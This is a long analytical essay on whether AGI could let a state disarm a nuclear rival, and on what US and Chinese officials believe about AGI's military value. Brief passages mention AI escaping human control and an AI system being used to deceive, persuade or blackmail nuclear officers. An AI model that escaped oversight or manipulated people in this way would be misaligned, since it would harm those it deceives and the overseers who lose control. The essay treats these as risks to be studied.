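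Strategists have argued for decades about how many surviving enemy warheads a government could tolerate, which is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could give a state a usable advantage well before it made a perfect strike possible.

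### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because radar hardly works under water and most sounds do not travel far. A state could use AI to combine sonar with magnetic sensors, which respond to steel hulls, and with satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up the faint surface wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale imagines a dense network of radar satellites, the first of which the United States plans to launch in 2028. He would add satellites that measure depth with laser pulses, which can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Neither kind of satellite could follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to do that. Their main weakness is difficulty operating without human help, which Pimpale expects AI to overcome.

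Winter-Levy accepts that AI will help find missile submarines but thinks the search will stay extremely hard. The attacker would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of increasingly noisy ocean, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Most underwater drones can't stay out for long or communicate secretly over great distances. A rival could also sabotage sensors near its own coast or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

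Soviet submarines are one partial precedent for a submarine force becoming vulnerable. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was quite good at tracking them because they were noisier than American submarines and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. The United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but the episode weakens the assumption that a nuclear power will always notice and fix such a problem quickly.

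AI looks more useful for finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China displays its launchers in parades, so there are pictures for training an AI system to recognise them. The system would only have to narrow each launcher's location to a small area, because in most public studies the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be.

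Mobile launchers are hard to target because the area they could be in grows quickly as they move. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be up to 10 kilometres away after ten minutes, so on open ground the attacker would have to cover about 314 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples that area. Faster trucks can therefore help a defender a good deal, as can tunnels, nets over roads and dummy vehicles, and none of these requires advanced AI. Crews have traditionally moved launchers at night or under cloud, but Pimpale's radar satellites would work in both conditions. In a crisis, the defender might shoot at those satellites, which would protect its launchers but could start the war.

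### Disabling command systems and stopping the survivors

A state could also try to prevent its rival from giving the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to do this, and the hardest to assess. The American nuclear command network consists of more than 150 systems, and some of them almost certainly have flaws. But an attacker couldn't safely test its malware on the real systems, because the rival might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to practise on a replica of a network that its rival keeps secret.

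Fearon adds that an attacker who cut a rival's communications would still have to destroy its weapons or overthrow its government before it restored contact. He recommends disconnecting nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protecting radio messages with encryption and printed tables of random codes. Some retaliation might not need an order. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country.

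Missile defence has about 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads. According to Winter-Levy, American officials are discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an attack on the scale Russia could mount. AI could make interceptors lighter and better at recognising decoys, but it would need reliable data to learn from, and rivals could disguise their missile tests to mislead it.

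Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities the same way. It could also hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits, or release underwater drones near ports. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, a country could move its missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy navies cannot follow.

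### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale's main argument is that a first strike has been out of reach because nobody could afford everything it required, not because it is physically impossible. He uses the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country that relies on missile defence will lose the spending contest. If AI does most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost only $100,000, and defence would become the better investment.

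His figures don't quite support that reversal. He predicts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would lower its price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the attacker could then add cheap decoys.

The company accounts Pimpale cites make even a tenfold reduction look ambitious. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration takes 21 to 22 percent, and manufacturing, materials and operations take the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects further savings because much of a component's price also pays for engineering. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can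 cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on military products, which involve more paperwork and need staff with security clearances. These points make big reductions plausible, and robots could increase them, but he doesn't show that they would reach a factor of ten.

The comparison also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, but a country with slightly older AI could also make its own missiles and decoys more cheaply. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on both powerful AI and a wide gap in AI ability that lasts for years.

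Pimpale also argues that more accurate missiles could weaken the moral and political restraints on using nuclear weapons. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so they carried very powerful warheads, and even a successful strike would probably have killed millions. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people, a number that governments have accepted in other wars. But the attacker could use small warheads against mobile launchers only if it knew exactly where they were. If it had to bombard large areas, many more people would die.

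### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Fearon thinks the greatest obstacle is that sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to carry out thousands of steps correctly, many of them at the same moment. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the plan would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. For the plan to be 99 percent reliable, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. A real plan would include backups, so these figures are only an illustration.

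Fearon argues, more importantly, that nobody would know a disarming strike's real odds of success. A state could attempt one only once, against an opponent that was hiding its preparations, so it could not learn from its mistakes the way engineers do with an air traffic system that runs every day. AI could run better simulations, but these would still depend on assumptions about the rival, and leaders would struggle to tell whether the new forecasts were more accurate or just more convincing. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. Acting on that report could mean launching hundreds of nuclear weapons.

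Some of the limits Fearon describes would apply to any intelligence. If a commander privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes, an AI system can't determine the choice before the order goes out. It also can't reliably predict events that depend on a great many small interactions, such as whether a particular war will turn nuclear.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim about *sensor fusion*, the task of combining readings from many instruments into one picture of where things are. In Fearon's summary, Geist argues that a splendid first strike involves some fusion problems that no possible computer could solve, because there is too little information and too much complexity.

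Suppose three sensors each detect 20 objects, and an analyst must work out which readings belong to the same object. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match them. No known method is sure to find the best match quickly in every such case, and each decoy adds more possibilities. A defender can also use AI to create more confusion. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of Geist's book, highlights his idea of "fog-of-war machines".

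Winter-Levy isn't sure that the problem is impossible in Geist's sense. Results of this kind concern guaranteed answers to the hardest cases, and an AI system might find good answers to most real ones. Better sensors might also remove much of the confusion before any computer had to process it. Geist's argument is more convincing as a reason the attacker would always have some doubt. A very good guess is enough for most military tasks, but an attacker that guesses wrong about one submarine could lose its largest cities.

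### What superiority can buy if deterrence survives

Fearon thinks even enormous superiority in other areas gains a state surprisingly little if its rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. He thinks conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding as long as its nuclear weapons survive, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as its strength.

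His example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and about 7 percent of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to protect it from a determined great power. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself, and the United States has failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economic advantage at a thousand to one. If that advantage isn't enough to dominate North Korea, Fearon sees little reason to think that an AI-driven economic boom would let one great power dominate another.

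The example shows how much a surviving deterrent can do for a weak country, but not that a deterrent would survive an attack by a state with superintelligence. It also mainly concerns invasion and the survival of a government. In the bidding that Fearon describes, a state would risk nuclear war over its most important interests but might give way on smaller ones. A state with much better AI could win many disputes over these smaller interests, and on Fearon's own theory of war that prospect could be enough to alarm its rival.

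Fearon accepts that AI could change conventional war. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian forces, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. If both sides could hack each other, each might also hesitate to begin a complicated operation because it couldn't be sure its own equipment would work. But a conventional attack could be much more effective for a while if a state could clear its own systems of enemy hackers while shutting down its rival's communications, though Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic.

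### Where Fearon's argument is weakest

Fearon makes another exception for mind control. If an AI system could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear command system, or a country's leaders, he offers no countermeasure. He considers near-universal control of people's minds fanciful, and thinks it would make nuclear strategy a minor concern anyway. But an attacker might gain a lot by using an AI system to persuade, deceive or blackmail just a few officers, who could reveal submarine patrol routes or help get malware into a disconnected network. They probably couldn't disable every weapon, so this would weaken Fearon's argument but not defeat it.

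His treatment of superintelligence is easier to challenge. He includes it in his use of "AGI", but calls the usual definition a placeholder and prefers to ask what such a system could not do. He compares speculation about unlimited powers to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. Anyone who assumes that superintelligence could do anything physics allows would have to conclude that states should destroy all work on it immediately, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would also make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

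Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare is now a real danger. They make this point about losing control of AI, but it also applies to unknown weapons. They also cite Deudney and Singh and compare people who ask whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might beat them.

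The reply is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it doesn't help estimate how large the risk is. Unknown weapons would still have to be built, work the first time and reach every hidden warhead, so Fearon's arguments about random choices and untested plans would still apply to many of these weapons. His list of countermeasures is less reassuring, because each one is meant for a method of attack that people already understand. His evidence supports the view he takes in most of the chapter, that a disarming strike is "not likely", better than it supports his flat statement in the conclusion that AGI will not undo the nuclear revolution.

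Fearon says his argument doesn't depend much on how soon AGI or superintelligence arrives. But many of his countermeasures take time to build, and a state has to recognise the danger before it starts building them, so they protect it well from an advance it can see coming but much less well from a sudden one.

### How efforts to restore deterrence could cause a war

Fearon concedes that AI might make retaliation less certain even if it never made a perfect strike possible. The threatened state would then try to restore its deterrent, which could set off an arms race. He doubts many leaders would launch a planned first strike in the meantime. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified fears could make states quick to fire.

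Several of the countermeasures would add to that danger. Missiles that need no contact with their base after launch would be safe from hackers, but nobody could call them back. Faster trucks would have more accidents, and officers with authority to launch on their own might act on a false alarm. Hiding nuclear weapons in a rival's cities would be especially dangerous, because the discovery of a single device could cause a crisis at least as serious as the Cuban missile crisis. Fearon is probably right that a frightened nuclear power could find a way to keep its ability to retaliate, but the world might be considerably more dangerous afterwards.

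The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) suggests that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation if they trust their ability to retaliate. He is tentative because military AI is still at an early stage. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues worry that a state losing ground might be especially tempted to automate its launch decisions. Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could have a huge effect on stability even if it never makes nuclear forces vulnerable.

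### Would a lead last long enough to use?

Turning ideas into military forces takes time. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for drone swarms would need factories, suppliers and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. He thinks the greatest military benefit of AI may go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, and that doing so may depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

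Winter-Levy compares two speeds, the speed at which the leading state turns AI progress into a military advantage and the speed at which its rivals adapt. The comparison can be written as a simple condition. Let B be the time the leader needs to build forces that can disarm its rival, N the time before the rival notices the danger, and C the time the rival then needs for countermeasures. The leader has a period in which it could attack only if:

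**B < N + C**

The leader's period of advantage lasts for N + C − B, where N is the time the rival takes to notice the project, C is the time it then takes to respond, and B is the time the leader takes to build the system. The figures in the following two examples are invented. If a network of satellites and interceptors takes six years to build, and the rival notices after one year and needs three more to respond, the rival will be ready two years before the leader. If the leader needs only six months to develop software that finds mobile launchers in data it already collects, and the rival takes a year to notice and another year to respond, the leader has 18 months in which to act.

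The second case is more worrying because the rival may see little sign of it. Winter-Levy notes that other countries would notice sensors all over the ocean or a huge missile defence system, but might not notice that American computers had become much better at analysing intelligence. But software alone can't supply interceptors or destroy a silo, so the changes that are easiest to hide would probably leave the leader furthest from a complete disarming strike.

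A lead in AI models is therefore different from a lead in military power. A rival whose models were eight months behind would have AI as good as the leader's original system for more than five of the six years in the first example. It could use that AI to design better decoys, protect its networks and look for weaknesses in the new defences. Many countermeasures don't need good AI. Even after an intelligence explosion, a lead of months would be decisive only if the leader could also build its forces in months. AI might greatly speed up design, but it would have less effect on the time needed to build factories, launch satellites and convince cautious generals that an untested plan would work.

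Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that theft could shorten the lead further, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware. But a thief would not get the leader's satellites or factories, and would gain less from one old copy of a model if the leader's systems were improving quickly. Similarly, Pimpale warns that sabotage has to come early, because by the time the lead is large, the leader will already have trained very capable systems.

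Even a brief military advantage might become permanent if its holder used it to carry out a successful disarming strike and then stopped the loser from rebuilding. But governments don't always use such opportunities. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate it and partly because they did not want another war.

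## What governments and militaries believe about AGI and military advantage

A government decides whether to attack based on what it believes. Fearon may be right that a state with AGI could almost never escape nuclear retaliation, but leaders who disagreed with him could still start a war. A government would have no such motive if its leaders had never considered the question.

Many officials believe that AI is militarily useful, for example because it can pick out targets in satellite images. Many also believe that it matters which country leads in AI, just as it matters which country builds the best aircraft. Most of what politicians and generals say about AI and national power supports only these beliefs, though commentators sometimes take it as proof that governments expect AGI to decide who dominates the world. Neither belief implies that AGI is near, and people who think it is near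 may still doubt that it would be decisive. A government would behave differently depending on which of these beliefs it held.

| Belief | What a government that held it would probably do |
|---|---|
| AI is militarily useful | Buy AI for targeting, logistics and intelligence analysis |
| Leadership in AI matters | Support its AI industry and restrict its rival's access to chips |
| AGI is near | Watch the leading developers closely and plan for AGI within a few years |
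| AGI would be decisive | Make every effort to get it first, or prepare to stop a rival from getting it |

A government has a strong motive for preventive attack only if it thinks a rival's AGI is both close and decisive. Suppose, using invented figures, that an American official sees a 40 percent chance that China will build AGI first within five years, and a 10 percent chance that this AGI would be decisive. The combined chance is 4 percent, far below the 25 percent that a threatened state would accept in Patell and Guest's example. The official could call AI a top priority and vote for AI budgets, yet see no reason to risk nuclear war by attacking a Chinese data centre.

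### What Washington has said and heard

The most explicit official American statement about racing to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. As Rendall and colleagues recount, its 2024 report called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The comparison with the atomic bomb implies that AGI would be worth a wartime effort, and racing makes little sense unless someone might build AGI fairly soon. The commission therefore seems to have believed that AGI was near and might be decisive. But it has no money or troops of its own, so its members risked little by recommending a programme that others would have to fund.

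President Trump has used the slogan that whoever wins AI wins. He has also insisted that the United States is "leading China, and all others", according to Rendall and colleagues. Both remarks show that he thinks leadership in AI matters. But the slogan doesn't mention AGI, and he could have made both remarks if he expected only better software and a richer economy.

On 4 October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees superintelligence as a national security matter. The force's name doesn't show that anyone there expects superintelligence soon or thinks it could defeat a nuclear power.

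We have better evidence of what officials in the Biden administration believed. According to Transformer, important members of that administration grew increasingly worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three ideas became popular in American policy circles at the time: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Transformer cites an Axios report on private conversations with Biden's senior officials, and describes how policy came to focus on slowing China by restricting its chip supply.

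Officials who talk to journalists anonymously still choose what to tell them, but they have less need to please voters. The chip restrictions are stronger evidence of what officials believe because they cost American companies sales and angered China. But a government might restrict chips just to stay ahead in an important industry. Transformer's main argument is that Silicon Valley persuaded Washington that there was a race, so some officials may have sincerely believed claims they first heard from companies with money at stake.

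In March 2025 Jim Mitre, who runs the RAND Corporation's division for global and emerging risks, testified before a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He called the emergence of AGI "plausible" but said its pace was uncertain and hotly debated.

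Mitre used "wonder weapon" to mean a decisive military capability that AGI might suddenly produce. His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not hack back. He called this a "splendid first cyber strike", borrowing the language of nuclear strategy, but he didn't claim that it would prevent nuclear retaliation. He also cited Horowitz's historical research to say that adopting a new military technology well has tended to matter more than inventing it, which is a reason to doubt that being first matters most.

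The other problems on his list were that AGI might teach amateurs to build dangerous weapons, that it might escape human control, and that pursuing it might cause instability. He warned, when discussing instability, that governments' beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology itself. In his testimony he treated AGI as plausible and a decisive advantage as possible. The testimony doesn't show how many of the senators who heard it agreed.

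Some people who work for the American armed forces are much more confident. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and predicts that strategic thought will be immediately and totally disrupted. He directs the Strategic Innovation Group at U.S. Space Command, and Marine Corps University Press published his article. But he states that the views are his own, and a military press can publish a provocative article that no commander agrees with.

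Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, is more cautious. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he says the effect of AGI depends on the timeframe and on how people use it. If AGI meant having 10,000 tireless Einsteins, he would expect many breakthroughs. The same conversation covers a system that combines phone records, radio signals and satellite images to help commanders act faster than Russian forces. Armed forces already have good evidence that such systems are useful, and can want more of them without any view on whether AGI would bring those breakthroughs.

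### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has also tested how people might advise a president on AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise called Two Moonshots. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and participants had to recommend a course of action to the president. They began with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American AI company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support.

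The participants spent much of the discussion on whether China could meet its deadline and whether the American company had built what it claimed. They also debated what was holding AI companies back, and often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation. They considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The participants disagreed about exactly how the United States would suffer if China built AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. Predd and his co-authors found that participants' answers to this question shaped their advice. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They also considered more seriously measures that might help American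 AI companies but would make the relationship with China less stable.

Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind China wanted an understanding with Beijing, even if the United States had to give up part of its lead. If AI could be reliably controlled, they would have much less reason to want that understanding, but participants who mainly feared falling behind would still want to push ahead.

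The exercise is good evidence that people can read the same reports and disagree about whether AGI would be decisive. RAND's summary doesn't identify the participants or give the number on each side, so it offers little evidence of what the American government thinks. The scenario also assumes that Beijing has launched a crash programme for AGI, though most China specialists doubt that it has.

### Whether American plans match the rhetoric

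Private companies pay for the leading American AI systems, advertise them and sell access to them. This suits a government that wants its industry to lead. Officials who expected AI to determine the survival of the state would more likely build it in a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project, which had its own factories and laboratories.

In its defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study where advanced AI was heading, including the possibility of AGI. Legislators presumably thought AGI plausible enough to study. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" fighting force and concentrates mostly on putting AI into everyday military use quickly, rather than on AGI. This is what one would expect from an organisation that considers AI useful and wants to lead in it.

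The Pentagon may not have been well placed to judge whether AGI would be decisive. According to a June 2025 essay in The Republic of Agora, the department did not appear to be developing tools to assess the accuracy of its AI-enabled military systems, or working out methodically how to use AI in war. If that was right, it could not reliably evaluate the systems it already had, let alone AGI, which did not yet exist.

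Experts outside the US government keep advising it to prepare, which suggests that they don't think it has. In his spoken testimony, Mitre told senators that the government should have plans ready in case China got ahead. About 17 months later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was still recommending an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene. Jacob Stokes, the CNAS study's lead author and a former White House official, writes that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies organised themselves to collect technological secrets. At an online event, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start considering what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese project.

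None of this proves that the United States has no plans to attack Chinese data centres. Such plans would be among its most closely guarded secrets, and neither Mitre nor Stokes would be free to discuss them. But the government's public decisions suggest that it doesn't expect a rival to overpower it soon. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) notes that in early September 2026, Washington still faced major decisions about how, or even whether, to restrict China's access to the most advanced chips. If the government were convinced that Chinese AGI would end American power, it would hardly have left that question open.

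### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Most Western specialists on Chinese AI policy think Beijing is not racing to AGI. The English translation of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article by two Chinese military academics, includes the translator's review of this debate. China's AI+ Action Plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI adoption across the economy of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Kyle Chan, a researcher at RAND, found that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI and that Xi Jinping did not use the term at a Politburo session on AI in April 2025. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, at Cambridge, found little evidence of a top-down effort to reach AGI and argued that the story of a race served the interests of Western companies.

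Some of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or the much more ordinary "general-purpose AI". The city of Beijing's measures to promote it covered computing infrastructure, data and applications, as any local AI policy might, and did not suggest that society was about to change radically. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI had quietly become central to Chinese strategy. The translator objects that Johnson relied heavily on documents that use this ambiguous term, and that much of his evidence fits the ordinary meaning better.

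Chinese legislators seem to have cooled on AGI around the time Americans were becoming excited about it. According to AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, which draws on reporting by ChinaTalk, some delegates to the national legislature's 2023 annual meeting called for an AGI moonshot. A year later, most of them saw AGI as a distant goal, and proposals for basic research on it tended to lose out to support for industry.

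The strongest contrary evidence comes from Chinese scientific papers, which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied for years. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* concludes that China is moving towards broadly capable AI as a matter of state policy, and that many credible Chinese scholars take the search for AGI seriously and have instructions to achieve a "first mover advantage". The page for CSET's *China's Embodied AI* summarizes earlier CSET work describing a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, including in "general AI" that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations.

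Some of this research takes a different approach from the large language models that American companies rely on. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes projects that expose AI to real-world problems in industry and public services, as part of China's "march to general AI". A foreign analyst who looked only for enormous training runs could therefore underestimate China's progress. It is also hard to separate the search for AGI from industrial policy in these projects, because an AI system that learns by helping to run a city is useful to the city whether or not it ever becomes AGI.

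CSET's evidence shows that the Chinese state supports research into broadly capable AI and would like to develop it first, but not that Xi expects AGI within a few years or thinks it would let China overcome the American nuclear deterrent. A government can pursue a scientific goal for decades without believing that its survival depends on reaching it first, as many have with nuclear fusion.

Chinese companies talk about AGI more openly than their government does. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Zhipu says his company exists to explore what AGI ultimately is. But these companies have far less computing power than their American rivals. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much.

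China's shortage of chips makes its behaviour harder to interpret. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China has concentrated on spreading cheap, nearly state-of-the-art models partly because American export controls limit what else it can do. A government that doubted AGI would be decisive might choose this strategy, but so might one that feared AGI and lacked the chips to race. If China's supply of chips improved, its spending would be clearer evidence of which is true.

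In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes considers four competing interpretations of China's intentions and concludes that its approach is a messy, still developing mixture of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This seems the best reading of the available evidence. China's leaders clearly think AI is useful and that leading in it matters, but there is much less sign that they think AGI is near.

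Some Chinese writers on foreign policy express strong interest in AGI without saying when they expect it to arrive. An essay in China-US Focus calls it an issue of "paramount strategic importance" that could reshape the distribution of international power. In 2026 Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at one of China's leading universities, argued that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but that no country can manage the technology's most serious risks alone, including those in cyber operations and biological research. It called for discussing AI safety at high-level meetings with the United States, which is at least compatible with the Chinese government seeing AI as more than a race.

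### What two Chinese military academics wrote

Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged that he couldn't see into China's defence sector, which makes the article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng valuable. *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published it in January 2025 in a column on "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for warfare built around AI. The column had more than 70 instalments by April 2023, so the PLA almost certainly considers AI militarily useful.

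Both authors are affiliated with the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. The two men spell out the ambiguous Chinese term once and then use the English abbreviation "AGI", which the translator takes as a sign that they mean something much more powerful than general-purpose software.

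Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons, mainly because it would speed up scientific and technological progress. They expect it to produce fast swarms of autonomous weapons that are strong in attack and hard to defend against. They are responding to the common view that AI only improves existing weapons. People who hold that view point to cyberwarfare, which many countries once expected to transform war and which now looks somewhat overrated.

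They then consider whether AGI could prevent wars by reducing miscalculation. Better intelligence would help, they say, but it could also make leaders overconfident and encourage desperate gambles. If AGI favoured the attacker, the best defensive strategy would be to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas and make war more likely. Finally, they urge readers to learn how to work with AGI and how to guard against an enemy's surprise attack using it. They teach future commanders, and their concern is close to the fear that could drive a preventive or preemptive war.

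Even so, Rong and Hu don't claim that AGI would be decisive against a nuclear power. They leave open whether it could become the "ultimate deterrent", partly because nobody knows whether people would trust machines with the authority to fire. They warn that inexperience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an enemy's abilities. They also think that AGI cannot grasp the practical side of war and that people must keep it under control. The newspaper's editor cautions that people who think they have completed 90 percent of the journey to advanced AI may later find that they had barely covered 10 percent.

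The article's translator found no visible follow-up in Chinese military writing during 2025 and 2026. That writing turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models, buying equipment and connecting AI to command systems. More ambitious work could be secret, but the public record suggests that China's military, much like the Pentagon, has thought about AGI's dangers and spends most of its effort on the AI it can get now.

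### What CNAS recommended, and how China reacted

Stokes's study caused a small international row in early September 2026, about a week after CNAS published it, mainly because headlines went beyond its recommendations. CNAS assumes, but does not predict, that AGI exists or is about to, and examines how this might affect the rivalry between the United States and China.

Its answer is that neither country would automatically become dominant by building AGI. The owner would have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which requires AGI to do valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives, and Stokes thinks this might sometimes prove impossible. He considers five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

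- economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- loss of control over the AI itself
- political upheaval

He discusses the limits of each, to bring some realism to a debate that he thinks often drifts into fantasy.

CNAS makes nine recommendations. Most are about investment, denying China American technology, tracking progress, protecting society from disruption and offering other countries an alternative to authoritarian AI. One is to create diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda. Only two involve direct action against a Chinese project. CNAS says the United States should hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

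An exercise of this kind could well conclude that an attack would be a terrible idea. Yet TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented bombing as Stokes's advice. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described what Stokes wrote more accurately, but wrongly said that the study assumes AGI is inevitable.

The headlines had some basis. The body of the study discusses what a country that had fallen behind might do, starting with sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also considers bomb and missile attacks, including preventive ones, which he calls the "most dangerous" option and the one with the greatest risk of escalation, as TechRadar itself reports. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in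 Washington, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

The study is therefore weak evidence that anyone in Washington believes AGI would be decisive. Stokes argues that dominance would not follow automatically from AGI, but wants the government to prepare in case it did. Governments rehearse many disasters they think unlikely. But the study does show that a former official takes the possibility of attacks on Chinese data centres seriously enough to examine it, and foreign readers noticed this.

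The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism and that China "will not let this fantasy succeed". It stressed CNAS's close ties to the American government. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded the think tank, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and Stokes used to work there too. The newspaper warned that some of the study's ideas could become official policy when people like them returned to government.

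Global Times also made Stokes sound more sinister than he was. He had said that policymakers should learn about AI and then "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", as an earlier generation did with nuclear weapons. The newspaper treated this as an admission that he had set out to influence policy from the start. The military channel of the Chinese website China.com ran the headline *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* ("'Extremely reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres", 2026).

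The newspaper speaks for the Chinese state and has good reason to sound outraged, so its reaction is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think of AGI. It says it fears American bombs and never claims that AGI would be decisive. But its reaction shows how an exercise meant to help Washington think ahead can look to Beijing like preparation for an attack. Americans could make the same mistake with Rong and Hu, who describe the danger of a first strike but don't recommend one.

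### How much public statements reveal

Officials have reasons to say things about AI that they don't fully believe. Armed forces want larger budgets, and companies that want contracts benefit from persuading them that the danger is great. A government that is ahead may boast to discourage its rival. A frightened government may keep quiet, because admitting that a rival's AGI would be decisive would reveal its weakness and might suggest that it was preparing to attack. Fearon's point that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength applies to their fears too.

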